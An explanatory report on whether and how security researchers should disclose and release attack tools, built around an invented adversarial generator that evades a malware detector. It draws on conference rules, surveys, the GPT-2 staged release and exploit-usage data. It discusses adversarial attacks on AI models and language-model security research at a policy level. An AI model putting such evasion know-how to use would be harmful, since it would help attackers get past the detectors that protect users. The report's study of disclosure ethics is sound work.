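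Under USENIX's separate call for artifacts, authors who couldn't convince reviewers that they had good reason to withhold an artifact had to share it or have the paper rejected. The call mentions zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that have no patch yet, as something authors might withhold for ethical reasons. Even then, they had to publish everything that wasn't sensitive.

### Warning vendors and delaying the paper

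USENIX expected authors to report a vulnerability to the responsible parties as soon as they found it, in case somebody else found it too. It could reject a paper if the authors hadn't reported the flaw before submission and gave no convincing reason for waiting. For flaws that affected many organisations, it suggested using a coordinator such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. If the open research detector in the invented example had no maintainer, the group would have to explain in its appendix whom it had tried to reach.

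Authors could also ask USENIX to delay publication of an accepted paper. USENIX normally put papers from the first of the year's two reviewing cycles online after the final files were due on 15 January 2026, but it kept embargoed papers private until the symposium opened on 12 August. An embargo made little difference to papers from the second cycle, because USENIX published all of them on 12 August.

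This schedule can give a vendor far more time than security companies' disclosure policies do. If the group had submitted its paper at the first deadline, on 26 August 2025, warned the vendor that day and later asked for an embargo, the vendor would have had 351 days, compared with 90 under Project Zero's old deadline. But USENIX lets authors post preprints and give talks during review, so the delay protects users only if the authors also keep quiet.

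### The 2027 rules and the other conferences

USENIX made the ethics appendix optional for its 2027 symposium, though it strongly encourages authors to include one, and kept the open-science appendix mandatory. Reviewers will still judge the ethics of every paper, but the organisers expect established kinds of research to need little analysis and want to reserve detailed analysis for new or substantial risks. A working evasion generator would presumably still need a proper ethics discussion.

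Authors can now withhold an artifact on broader grounds. The 2027 call accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason and doesn't mention whether defences are in place. This wording suits work on detectors better, because the group could argue that its generator will stay dangerous after the vendor's update. It is also easier to abuse, since almost any attack tool carries some adversarial risk.

The IEEE S&P conference requires authors to fill in an ethics field when they register a paper, although they may enter "None". Authors who develop new attack tools should discuss in detail whether and how someone could use them for harm. They must also disclose any kind of vulnerability in deployed systems by the rebuttal deadline, the last date for answering reviewers' questions. This rule seems broad enough to include a commercial detector's failure to catch altered malware, even though such a failure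 fits awkwardly into the CVE catalogue. IEEE S&P encourages authors to share artifacts but doesn't require it.

NDSS leaves the ethics section optional for 2027 and encourages authors to release artifacts but does not require it. If a paper reports a potentially high-impact vulnerability, the authors should report it to those affected or at least discuss their plan for doing so. NDSS can still reject a scientifically strong paper that handles ethical concerns badly.

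The fourth conference, ACM CCS, requires 2026 papers to include an ethics section if they raise concerns, for example by analysing real-world vulnerabilities. CCS follows USENIX's 2026 ethics policy, which USENIX has since relaxed. ACM SIGSAC's *Call for Papers* also requires authors to provide their artifacts within three days of submission or explain why they can't.

| Conference | Ethics discussion | Artifacts | Warning vendors |
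|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Mandatory appendix | Due with the paper, unless the authors justify an omission | As soon as the authors find the flaw, unless they justify a delay |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Strongly encouraged | Due within three days of the paper, unless the authors justify an omission | Refers authors to the 2026 ethics guidelines |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | Mandatory field on the submission form | Encouraged | By the rebuttal deadline |
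| NDSS 2027 | Optional section | Encouraged | Disclosure or a plan, for high-impact flaws |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Mandatory if the paper raises concerns | Due within three days of the paper, unless the authors explain why not | Follows USENIX's 2026 ethics policy |

The group could therefore keep the generator's code private at IEEE S&P or NDSS without defending that choice in an open-science appendix, while at USENIX or ACM CCS it would have to give reasons. None of these conferences bans attack tools or forces authors to publish every tool they build. Their rules come closest to a mixture of coordinated disclosure and restricted release, although USENIX and ACM CCS expect openness by default.

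### Research ethics committees

At IEEE S&P, reviewers can refer a worrying paper to a research ethics committee, whose members also belong to the programme committee that selects papers. The ethics committee can suggest rejection, but the conference chairs decide. NDSS has a similar body called an Ethics Review Board.

Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, link the creation of such committees partly to a dispute over research on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Researchers had tested whether they could slip vulnerabilities into the kernel without telling its developers. IEEE S&P accepted their paper, which was later withdrawn. Their university's ethics board decided that the study didn't involve human subjects.

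A university board could easily reach the same decision about an evasion generator, since the experiment has no human participants and the possible victims are strangers. USENIX and ACM CCS therefore don't treat a board's approval as sufficient. USENIX, IEEE S&P and NDSS all point authors to the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computer security research. The US Department of Homeland Security has archived that report without naming a replacement.

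### Showing reviewers a restricted tool

For 2027, USENIX asks authors to give reviewers even the artifacts they won't make public, if at all possible. This would let independent reviewers run an attack program before publication even if the paper, like *Whetstones*, withholds it from the public.

Each reviewer who gets the tool might also leak it. Reviewers must keep artifacts confidential, but they are anonymous, and authors must share files through links that don't track who opens them. If the group's generator appeared on a criminal forum, the group probably couldn't trace the leak the way the Shellter Project traced its own.

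The submission system is another weak point. In January 2026, ACM CCS announced that intruders had breached its submission system, HotCRP, and downloaded about 500 PDF files and attachments. The other three conferences also use HotCRP. ACM CCS requires authors to put the address of their artifact website in the paper, so a stolen PDF could lead to any code the authors had shared with reviewers. Even a paper without code could help an attacker if it described a weakness the vendor hadn't yet dealt with.

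The group could reduce these risks by letting reviewers send files to a generator on its own server, as it might do for vendors. It would have to run the server without recording who used it, and reviewers couldn't inspect the code.

### Hosting and the law

USENIX required artifacts for the 2026 symposium to be on a platform with permanent storage, which excluded personal websites and GitHub. It recommended the research repository Zenodo, which lets authors restrict access to sensitive files and handle requests for them. The group could put the generator in a restricted deposit and everything else in a public one. Authors who restricted files that weren't sensitive would lose their acceptance.

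A restricted deposit keeps the files when the authors change jobs, but someone still has to answer access requests. Permanent storage is less attractive for a public tool. USENIX makes acceptance conditional on the artifacts staying available, so an author who later learns that criminals are using the code may find it hard to take down.

The conferences leave most legal questions to authors. USENIX encourages authors to consider whether their research is legal, while IEEE S&P and NDSS may reject a paper over legal concerns. Whether the research is legal depends on where the authors work, because laws differ between countries and sometimes between states or provinces.

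In the United States, according to Lent and colleagues, the exemption for security research comes from Department of Justice guidelines, updated in 2022, rather than from a statute. The guidelines say that prosecutors should not charge people who do such research in good faith. Much of this work may therefore be unlawful but go unprosecuted. The guidelines protect researchers less than a statute would, because the department can rewrite them and they don't prevent a company from suing.

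Lent and colleagues explain that security researchers normally need consent to test a system on somebody else's servers, but generally don't seek it for software on their own machines, even if the tests break the licence agreement. By this custom, the group could run its 1,000 files against an installed copy of the commercial product but should ask the vendor before sending them to its cloud service. USENIX also expects authors to weigh the risks before they break any terms of service. The group should get separate legal advice on whether it may hand out a working generator, because permission to test a product doesn't settle that question.

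### What papers reported in 2024

Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers from the four leading conferences in 2024. They found no discussion of ethics in 839 (73%). Of the other 315 papers, 270 had a dedicated ethics section and 45 discussed the subject elsewhere. Of all the papers, 257 (22%) mentioned vulnerability disclosure.

These figures describe conduct from before the stricter rules, so they aren't evidence that authors broke them. None of the four conferences required an ethics discussion in 2024. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2024) listed the open-science policy and ethics guidelines as new for the following year.

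The 73% also overstates the problem, because most of the 839 papers presented theory, proofs, better system designs or ways to detect vulnerabilities. They didn't report a specific flaw, so many of their authors had nobody to warn. The survey doesn't separate papers that released attack tools from the rest, so it can't be used to measure how often researchers who built evasion generators discussed the risks.

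Researchers seem to think about ethics mainly when people take part in their experiments. Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with 213 of the other 1,038 (about 21%). Evasion research usually doesn't involve human subjects, but a released tool can harm many more people than a badly run interview.

Only 159 papers discussed balancing or reducing risks, the part of an ethics discussion most relevant to whether to release a tool. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that authors more often reported disclosing a flaw. A report to the vendor is easier to describe briefly than a judgement about who will use the code.

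The counts are probably sound but not exact. Three researchers coded the first 30 papers together, and two of them then worked independently, comparing results after every 30 papers. After 460 papers, each remaining paper was coded by one person, and the lead author checked a random 10% of the total. The researchers may have missed discussions that used unfamiliar wording. They also recorded only what authors wrote, so an author who warned a vendor but didn't mention it would not be counted.

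### Reviewers who disagree

Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 security researchers, several of whom had served as reviewers or on ethics committees. Many wanted clearer standards, and some thought reviewers applied the existing ones inconsistently. One described people who thought attacking an American company's firewall was unethical but breaching the Great Firewall of China was ethical, yet insisted that ethics were clear-cut. Another said a reviewer had misjudged a study by assuming that students everywhere share rooms.

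Reviewers also rely on what authors report. One interviewee said that a reviewer can't determine whether a study was ethical, only whether the authors addressed ethics in the paper. With an evasion tool, a reviewer can't check whether the lab was secure or how much the authors told the vendor.

The interviewees disagreed about what to do with a paper whose methods they considered unethical. Some would reject it at once to avoid setting a precedent. Others thought that rejection came too late to prevent the harm and that the authors could publish elsewhere. As a partial compromise, IEEE S&P publishes a short review with each accepted paper, including any concerns that the authors haven't resolved.

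Several interviewees wanted a body that could advise researchers before they started, although nobody knew who would pay for it or staff it. Late review can't change an experiment on live systems that has already ended, but it can still influence whether code is released. When reviewers see the group's paper, the group has already built and tested its generator but may not have given the code to anyone.

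Some interviewees worried about empty compliance, and one objected to requiring an ethics section in every paper because authors would fill it with standard phrases. USENIX's 2027 change may reduce that problem, but it relies on authors to recognise when their work is risky. Interviewees already relied largely on instinct, experience and colleagues' advice.

The interviews can't show how common these opinions are. Sri Ramulu and colleagues recruited people through their own professional network, and everyone who agreed to take part probably had some interest in ethics. Researchers they approached in India, Russia, Hong Kong and several other places didn't reply.

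### Papers on attacking language models

Lent and colleagues studied a younger field, the security of language-processing models, where many researchers don't have a security background. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of peer-reviewed papers on language processing, for "security" together with terms such as "adversarial" and "backdoor". They found 80 relevant papers, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024.

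They found no ethics discussion in 41 of the papers (51%). That is a smaller share than in the four security conferences, but the comparison is misleading because every paper in this sample concerned an attack or a defence, while the larger survey included a lot of theory.

None of the 80 papers stated that its authors had followed coordinated vulnerability disclosure. If the 80 were a random sample, the true share of papers stating this would probably be below 4%.

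The papers weren't a random sample, but Lent and colleagues checked how much of the field the sample covered. They traced papers that cited 11 well-known works on language models and filtered the results for security terms. About 200 of the papers they found had appeared at the field's main conferences, and 70 of those, about a third, were in the sample. The keywords may have favoured some kinds of paper, and the sample leaves out preprints, where many new attacks first appear.

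Many authors in the sample may have thought they had nobody to warn, because they often attacked models they had trained themselves or older public ones such as Google's BERT. Lent and colleagues reply that people still use these public models and their makers still distribute them, so authors could have tried to warn the makers. Some papers on attacks against newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, also didn't mention disclosure. Researchers in this field also like to test an attack on as many models as possible, and each extra model can mean another company to contact.

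Disclosure does sometimes work. Lent and colleagues mention a 2024 paper, outside their sample, whose authors extracted part of a commercial language model, reported the weakness to OpenAI, and published only after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

The survey also found that 36% of the papers were functionally closed-source, meaning that they provided no code, a broken link or an empty repository. Lent and colleagues see this as a failure to help defenders. The figure includes papers about defences, and it doesn't distinguish authors who withheld dangerous code from those who never got round to uploading it. Many of these papers may therefore lack code more because of neglect than caution.

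## Whether the software precedent fits flaws that cannot be fully patched

An embargo protects users only if someone can reduce the risk before it ends, and a detector's vendor may only be able to make evasion harder, not prevent it. Some people conclude that authors should publish less, and others that authors should warn more people.

### What decides whether publication helps

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out a framework for deciding whether publishing research does more to help people misuse it or to help others prevent misuse. They leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so finding that publication would do more to help misuse isn't enough by itself to justify withholding a paper.

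Two factors determine how much attackers gain from a publication. The first is counterfactual possession, meaning whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or getting it from other attackers. The second is their capacity to absorb and apply it, which means noticing the research, understanding it and having whatever else they need to use it. Research meant for defenders can also help attackers, since a description of a detector shows what they must avoid.

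Authors often argue that another group would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument because every group could use it to excuse its own release. They want each group to ask what decision it would like the whole field to make.

Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this range depends on what is released. Code mainly helps less skilled attackers, because skilled ones could rebuild it from the paper, and a trained model helps people who can't afford to train one.

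The same two factors apply to defenders, along with three more: how many extra people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how much it costs to spread. Applied to the university group's generator, the framework gives roughly these answers:

| Factor | Ordinary software bug | The group's generator |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers would have it anyway | Often, because others may find the same bug | The idea, yes; the working generator, probably not |
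| Attackers could use it | Easily, once somebody publishes working code | Easily with the packaged tool, with much more effort from the paper |
| Defenders would have it anyway | Often not, because it is one hidden bug among many | They know that evasion is possible, but perhaps not which changes beat their product |
| Defenders could use it | Yes, because it leads them to the faulty code | Large vendors could; small teams might need the code |
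| More people would work on a solution | Mainly the vendor's own programmers | Several vendors and some researchers |
| An effective solution exists | Usually a complete patch | Usually a partial fix |
| The solution is cheap to spread | Yes, through automatic updates | Yes, once the vendor has paid for retraining |

The framework doesn't assign weights to its factors, so two people could agree on every entry and still disagree about the release. But it does show that the generator differs from a software bug mainly in lacking a complete fix.

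### Software bugs and master keys

Shevlane and Dafoe think software flaws should often be disclosed because a vendor can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users often receive it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding such flaws themselves. These facts make a reasonable case for publication, at least after the vendor has had time to prepare.

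Their counterexample is Matt Blaze's paper on master keys, which Schneier defended. Blaze showed how to work out the master key for a whole building from a key that opens one door. He wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up the master-key system. Giving it up means losing the convenience the system was bought for and sending someone to every building to change the locks.

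Blaze came from computer security, where people often say that disclosure lets users make their own decisions. As Shevlane and Dafoe point out, this assumes users have a good option, but a hotel that already had a master-key system on 200 doors did not have one.

The vendor of a malware detector can update every copy quickly, as with other software, but a weakness may be built into the way the detector works.

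Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI can exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from recognising each other by voice.

That reason doesn't apply directly to the group's generator, which fools a program, but Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that attackers can train an AI system against a detector until its output evades detection. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that the articles left after filtering by their detector were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of these new examples. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. It is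 also a reason to send vendors many altered files to train on.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 was an early test of delaying publication when there was no patch to wait for. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) in February 2019, then 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Shevlane and Dafoe note that OpenAI called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security.

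OpenAI used the delay for research. OpenAI said that by August four research organisations were analysing the unreleased full model, studying among other things how easily its text could deceive readers and how well detectors could recognise it. OpenAI had also written a legal agreement that others could use to share models privately.

OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text and said this wasn't good enough to use alone. It had earlier estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If a website receives a million genuine posts a day, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of them produces 50,000 false alarms, compared with 1,000 at 0.1%. OpenAI released its detector anyway, while admitting that the release would help people evade it.

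OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model partly because its text was only slightly more convincing than that of the previous, 774-million-parameter version. People rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the previous version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Critics thought OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 was futile. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show how easy replication was. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software embargoes often last only about a month. The comparison is weak because a month is often long enough to patch software, and GPT-2 had no patch.

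OpenAI learned something from each stage before deciding on the next. The university group could copy this by releasing a weak version of its generator first and watching what happened. But misuse would be hard to see, because a successful evasion attack doesn't trigger an alert in the detector it evades.

### A notice with no vendor

In March 2020 CERT/CC applied the software procedure to the general weakness behind adversarial examples, publishing Vulnerability Note VU#425163. Unlike most such notes, it concerns an algorithm rather than a product. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts the network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. It aims for the parameters θ that minimise the average error, or loss:

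min_θ E[L(f(θ, x), y)]

Here f(θ, x) is the network's output for input x, y is the correct label and L measures how wrong the output is. In practice, training finds only a good approximation, and an attacker can then make a small change to x to get a different label of their choice. CERT/CC says the known attacks took between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers. Its examples include glasses that fool face recognition and stickers on a closed road that made a Tesla change lanes.

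In its note, CERT/CC said it knew of no practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, but warned that this makes attacks harder, not impossible. It also recommended adding other defences around the model, especially in security tools, because attackers choose the inputs to those tools. The note wasn't about any particular product, so CERT/CC notified no vendors and listed none, and its usual 45-day disclosure deadline would have served no purpose.

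*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), which shares three of the note's four authors, examined what would happen if such flaws received CVE numbers. It concluded that VU#425163 qualified for one under the rules of the time. Those rules gave an algorithm a single number if there was no secure way to use it, and the hash function MD5 already had one. But several people at CERT/CC preferred to treat the problem as a general category of weakness, partly because gradient descent has no owner.

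Other parts of the procedure worked badly. When Spring and colleagues tried to score the flaw's severity, they got 10 out of 10, because in the worst case the algorithm might be steering a car. They suspected the scoring system was at fault. There was no list of products that used the algorithm, so a coordinator couldn't tell whom to warn. Researchers on adversarial examples also tended to publish without warning anybody, which Spring and colleagues call a "zero notification paradigm".

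They wrote that numbering these flaws could leave organisations knowing exactly which of their systems were vulnerable but with no patch to install. They admitted that this was a little overdramatic. An organisation can still restrict access to a vulnerable system or decide that it isn't worth the risk.

VU#425163 is a better precedent for the general idea of fooling a model than for the group's generator. The generator beats a commercial product from a known vendor, so the group can still warn the vendor privately, even though the fix may be incomplete.

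### Four differences from software bugs

Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe four ways in which machine-learning flaws tend to differ from ordinary ones:

- **Patching is harder.** Fixes often close only part of the hole, and they can be expensive or make the model worse.
- **Many systems will stay vulnerable.** A vendor may know about a flaw and leave it, because no full fix exists, retraining costs too much, accuracy would suffer, or protection against one attack would help another.
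- **A flaw can be specific to one user.** A system that adapts to its user's voice or network may have weaknesses that other copies lack.
- **Proof-of-concept attacks are less useful to attackers.** They often fail outside the laboratory.

The winner of a 2018 contest to defend image classifiers illustrates the drawbacks a partial fix can have. Reportedly, its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, its training took over a billion additional images, and attacks still worked more than half the time.

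The figures come from *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which gives slightly different details. The fall in accuracy from 78.91% to 62.32% was for a comparison model that had adversarial training but not feature denoising. With feature denoising, the same design's accuracy fell from 79.08% to 65.30% on unaltered pictures, and was 42.6% under the strongest attack. Adversarial training took about 30 times as much computation as ordinary training.

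The brief's statement that attacks worked more than half the time also understates how well the defence worked, though the defence was costly and incomplete. The model's error rate under the strongest attack was 57.4%, but this includes pictures it would have got wrong anyway. The attack made it misclassify roughly 35% of the pictures it had previously got right.

### How far robustness has improved

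Image classifiers have since become harder to fool. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the most robust model classified 78.80% of pictures correctly when they were unaltered and 62.12% under attack. On CIFAR-10, an easier collection, the best model classified 93.6% correctly when unaltered and 75.28% under attack. In both cases, the attack turned about a fifth of the correct answers into wrong ones.

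These ImageNet results aren't directly comparable with the 2018 ones, because Xie and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel about four times as much. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) allows a fairer comparison because it re-tested older models with the smaller change. A model from 2020 got 40.0% of pictures right under attack. Bunzel's best ImageNet model, published in 2024, scored about 22 points higher, though the re-test used only 1,000 pictures.

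Making a model robust still reduces its accuracy. The robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary models of the same design. That figure does not translate directly into a false alarm rate for a malware detector, but vendors can tolerate little loss of accuracy.

The newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024, so the figures may miss later improvements. But Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, say that even protection against small, well-defined changes remains "largely unsolved", and that researchers have moved on to harder problems with language models. They accept that newer language models may be harder to attack on average, but see little improvement against the strongest attacks. They also say outsiders struggle to measure progress when companies change closed systems without announcing it.

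A vendor may value an average improvement because it stops many unskilled attackers. But it is a poor basis for ending an embargo, since publication will alert skilled attackers to the fix. Researchers have already broken more than 50 published defences by adapting their attacks to them, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). A vendor should therefore let the group try to beat the new detector before either of them calls the problem fixed.

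The image results probably also understate how hard the problem is for malware, because they limit the attacker to small changes. Spring and colleagues point out that someone who can edit a file can usually change as much of it as they like.

### Similar premises, different advice

Shevlane and Dafoe treat the difficulty of fixing these flaws as a reason for caution, because publication helps defenders less when no good solution exists. Lohn and Hoffman start from the same difficulty but want disclosure to reach users and their security teams as well as vendors, and to include proof-of-concept attacks more often.

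The two pairs differ partly in what they count as a solution. Shevlane and Dafoe stress whether anyone can remove the weakness and spread the fix easily. Lohn and Hoffman put more hope in measures that reduce the damage, such as adding a second sensor or turning off face recognition on a phone that holds sensitive data. Users can't take these measures if nobody tells them about the weakness. Lohn and Hoffman cite the British government as an example of the opposite approach, since its policy is not to disclose flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing one such flaw brings no security benefit. If governments treated detectors this way, customers might never hear about attacks they could partly guard against.

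Researchers also disagree about how much attackers gain. Shevlane and Dafoe worry that code and trained models will help people who couldn't have built them. Lohn and Hoffman consider proof-of-concept attacks on machine learning a "less risky prospect" than those on ordinary software, because the attacks are fragile. Their example is a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from an image classifier. The disguise fails if the classifier recognises the launcher in a single frame.

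Malware is nearly the opposite of that example. The attacker needs only one success, the file reaches the detector unchanged, and the attacker can often test it on a copy of the product first. Fragility is therefore a weak reason to publish the group's generator, though this doesn't show how often criminals use released tools.

The two papers also address different threats. Shevlane and Dafoe write mostly about AI used as a weapon, such as a text generator. Lohn and Hoffman write about AI as the target, so they treat an attack as evidence of a flaw that the system's owner should know about. The group's generator is both a weapon and evidence of a flaw.

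Lohn and Hoffman recommend proof-of-concept attacks partly because a customer whose model has adapted to its own network can't look up a version number to see whether the model is vulnerable, so someone has to run the attack. This reasoning is strong for a detector that learns each customer's normal activity. It is weaker for an antivirus product that is the same for everyone, because the vendor can run the test once for all its customers. The group could tell customers about the weakness and give the generator only to the vendor and a few testers, which would follow most of the brief's advice.

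### A year of exposure

A calculation like Schneier's, again with invented numbers, can show what an embargo achieves. Suppose attackers who know about a flaw already make one attempt a day, and publication raises this to ten. Each attempt has a 90% chance of success until the vendor acts, which takes 90 days. A patch for a software bug then reaches everybody and cuts the success rate to zero, but retraining the detector against the generator cuts it only to 30%.

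Exposure is the expected number of successful attacks, or attempts multiplied by the success rate. With a 90-day embargo, the totals for the year are:

Bug: (90 × 1 × 0.9) + (275 × 10 × 0) = 81

Generator: (90 × 1 × 0.9) + (275 × 10 × 0.3) = 906

| What the researchers do | Bug | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 810 | 1,635 |
| Warn the vendor and publish after 90 days | 81 | 906 |
| Warn the vendor and never publish | 81 | 164 |
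| Tell nobody, so the vendor does nothing | 329 | 329 |

The embargo prevents 729 successful attacks in each case, which is 90% of the bug's total but only 45% of the generator's. After the embargo ends, the bug does no more harm, while the generator still allows three successful attacks a day.

Compared with telling nobody, publishing after an embargo is much better for the bug but much worse for the generator, even though silence leaves the detector unimproved. The lowest total comes from warning the vendor and never publishing. But the total in this row depends on the vendor retraining its detector without any threat of publication, which Schneier's account of the early years gives reason to doubt.

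If the group waited 180 days, the generator's total would fall from 906 to 663. This drop overstates the benefit of the longer embargo, because the vendor finished its work on day 90 and the extra wait only delays the increase in attacks.

By the earlier inequality, publication leaves users worse off than silence in the long run if it more than triples the number of attempts, because the success rate falls by a factor of three, from 90% to 30%. A paper without code might stay under that limit, while a packaged tool could easily exceed it. If attackers also retrained the generator against the new detector and got its success rate back up to 60%, the total after a 90-day embargo would rise to 1,731.

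Fewer attacks succeed if customers can protect themselves, as Lohn and Hoffman hope. Suppose the group publishes everything after 90 days and customers respond by adding a second detector or restricting which programs may run. These defenses would have to stop 70% of the attacks that the retrained detector misses just to bring the year's total back down to 329.

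## Whether attackers gain from released tools

The last calculation assumed, for illustration, that publication raises the number of attacks from one a day to ten. Much of the disagreement over releasing tools is about the actual effect. There is good evidence that criminals and government hackers use published attack tools, but it is harder to tell how many attacks they would have made without them. There is very little evidence about adversarial example generators in particular.

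### Who uses published attack tools

Paul Litvak (2020) noted in *VB2020* that security researchers had argued for years over whether to release attack tools, with very little evidence on either side. Litvak, who worked at the security company Intezer, tried to supply some by mapping which known hacking groups used which open-source tools. He concentrated on libraries, which programmers build into larger programs, because vendors' malware reports hadn't covered them. His software compiled dozens of libraries in many ways and searched Intezer's malware database for matching code.

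The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports that a researcher checked 80 projects against thousands of samples that vendors had attributed to particular groups, then added 29 script-based tools from existing reports, for a total of 109. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives the total as 129. The researcher found that all sorts of attackers used open tools, from the cybercrime operation TrickBot to DarkHotel, a group linked to a government. The most popular were libraries that run code inside another program's memory, and remote access trojans, which let an attacker control an infected computer.

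Matching code is strong evidence that a group used a tool, but it doesn't show what the group would have done without it. For password theft, researchers' releases seem to have added little. Attackers seldom adopted open tools for stealing passwords, and Litvak's explanation, as ZDNet reports it, was that criminals could already get better ones on underground forums.

Attackers also rarely used tools that required deeper understanding, however powerful the tools were. Litvak therefore suggested that researchers make their releases complicated, or include odd values that make the resulting malware easy to recognise.

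This is mildly reassuring for the university group. To use its generator, an attacker needs a supply of malware, a detector to train it against and somebody who can tell whether the output still works. A packaged tool with a manual would remove much of that difficulty. A language model that can explain unfamiliar code might do the same, and attackers have far better ones now than in 2020.

Skilled attackers also use public tools, sometimes even when they could write their own. For two years, a sophisticated group called Turla used Metasploit, a free attack framework, to get its first foothold in networks. Litvak told The Daily Swig that this gave the group some anonymity, because defenders who caught the intrusion early found only a tool that anyone could have used. A public evasion generator could offer the same anonymity, so it might help even a group that could have built one itself.

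Counts of attackers' servers also show heavy use of such tools. In 2020 the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future identified more than 10,000 servers that attackers used to control infected machines. Of these, 1,441 ran Cobalt Strike and 1,122 ran Metasploit (Recorded Future, 2021), together 25% of the total according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*. These counts overrepresent well-known tools, because a scanner can only recognise software whose fingerprint it has, and they measure servers rather than victims.

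Cobalt Strike, the most common tool on the list, is a commercial product. Recorded Future cites findings by PwC and BlackBerry that most of the deployments they examined used cracked or trial versions. Criminals therefore obtained it despite its price and licence, much as they did Shellter.

Attackers can adopt new tools quickly. LinuxInsider, citing the security company Silent Push, reports that the ransomware groups Akira and Fog have adopted AdaptixC2, a fairly new open-source framework for authorised testing. MITRE keeps a running list of similar cases in ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities*. The list also includes groups that used PsExec, an ordinary program for managing Windows computers, so an entry doesn't always mean a security researcher's release helped an attacker.

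### What happens when exploit code appears

Public exploit code, which takes advantage of a particular software flaw, is the closest thing to a released evasion tool that researchers have studied at scale. Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) covers almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020, using records from nearly 500 organisations and data on attacks, some of it from the security company Fortinet. Kenna, which commissioned the work, sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first.

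Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of these flaws, attackers had used 3.7% of them, and 1.3% fell into both groups. Dividing these figures, and the equivalent ones for older flaws, gives the rates below.

| Flaws published | Exploited, among flaws with public code | Exploited, among flaws without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2017 | 5.4% | 0.8% | About 7 |
| 2017–2020 | 20% | 2.6% | About 8 |

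In the later period, four out of five flaws with public exploit code had no recorded attacks. About two thirds of the flaws that attackers did use had no known public exploit code, so attackers evidently don't depend on it. But among exploited flaws, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much recorded attack activity and affected six times as many organisations.

Exploit code released before the patch appeared to do the most damage. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute, 2020) followed 473 exploited flaws and found that attackers held the advantage for about 9 of 15 months, or 12 when code preceded the patch. Attacks on those flaws came an average of 47 days earlier than attacks on flaws whose code followed the patch. The next volume put the gap at 98 days, but Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute warn against reading much into the exact number,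 because a longer study produces a larger gap.

Detection rules tended to arrive later when exploit code came out before the patch, which counts against the possibility that early code only made attacks easier to see by helping defenders write those rules. Less than 0.2% of all recorded attack activity occurred on the first day a rule was in use, so there was no large backlog of unnoticed attacks. Organisations also took about ten days longer to fix flaws when code was released early. The analysts concluded that releasing exploits before patches helps attackers, and wrote that they had ruled out every other explanation.

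### Why the code may not be the cause

Their three hypotheses leave out an obvious alternative. People tend to write exploit code for flaws that matter, such as easily reached ones in popular software, and attackers want the same flaws for the same reasons.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could explain. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 flaws matter, and that attackers exploit 40% of those and 1% of the rest, whether or not anyone has published code. Researchers write code for 50 of the flaws that matter and 36 of the others. Attackers then exploit about 20 of the 86 flaws with code (24%) and about 29 of the 914 without it (3%). The ratio of the two rates is between seven and eight, as in the real data, even though the code had no effect.

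Selection probably doesn't explain all of the difference in attack activity. The analysts also compared only flaws that allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on somebody else's computer. This should have made the two groups more alike and reduced the difference, but it grew to nearly 30-fold. These flaws still vary a lot in how many computers they affect, but the result is evidence for a real effect.

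The first volume of *Prioritization to Prediction*, by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, reports that detected attacks increase fivefold when exploit code is released. Because this is a change over time, it is harder to attribute to differences between flaws. However, half of all exploits appeared within two weeks of the flaw's publication, when the advisory and any news coverage were also drawing attackers' attention to it.

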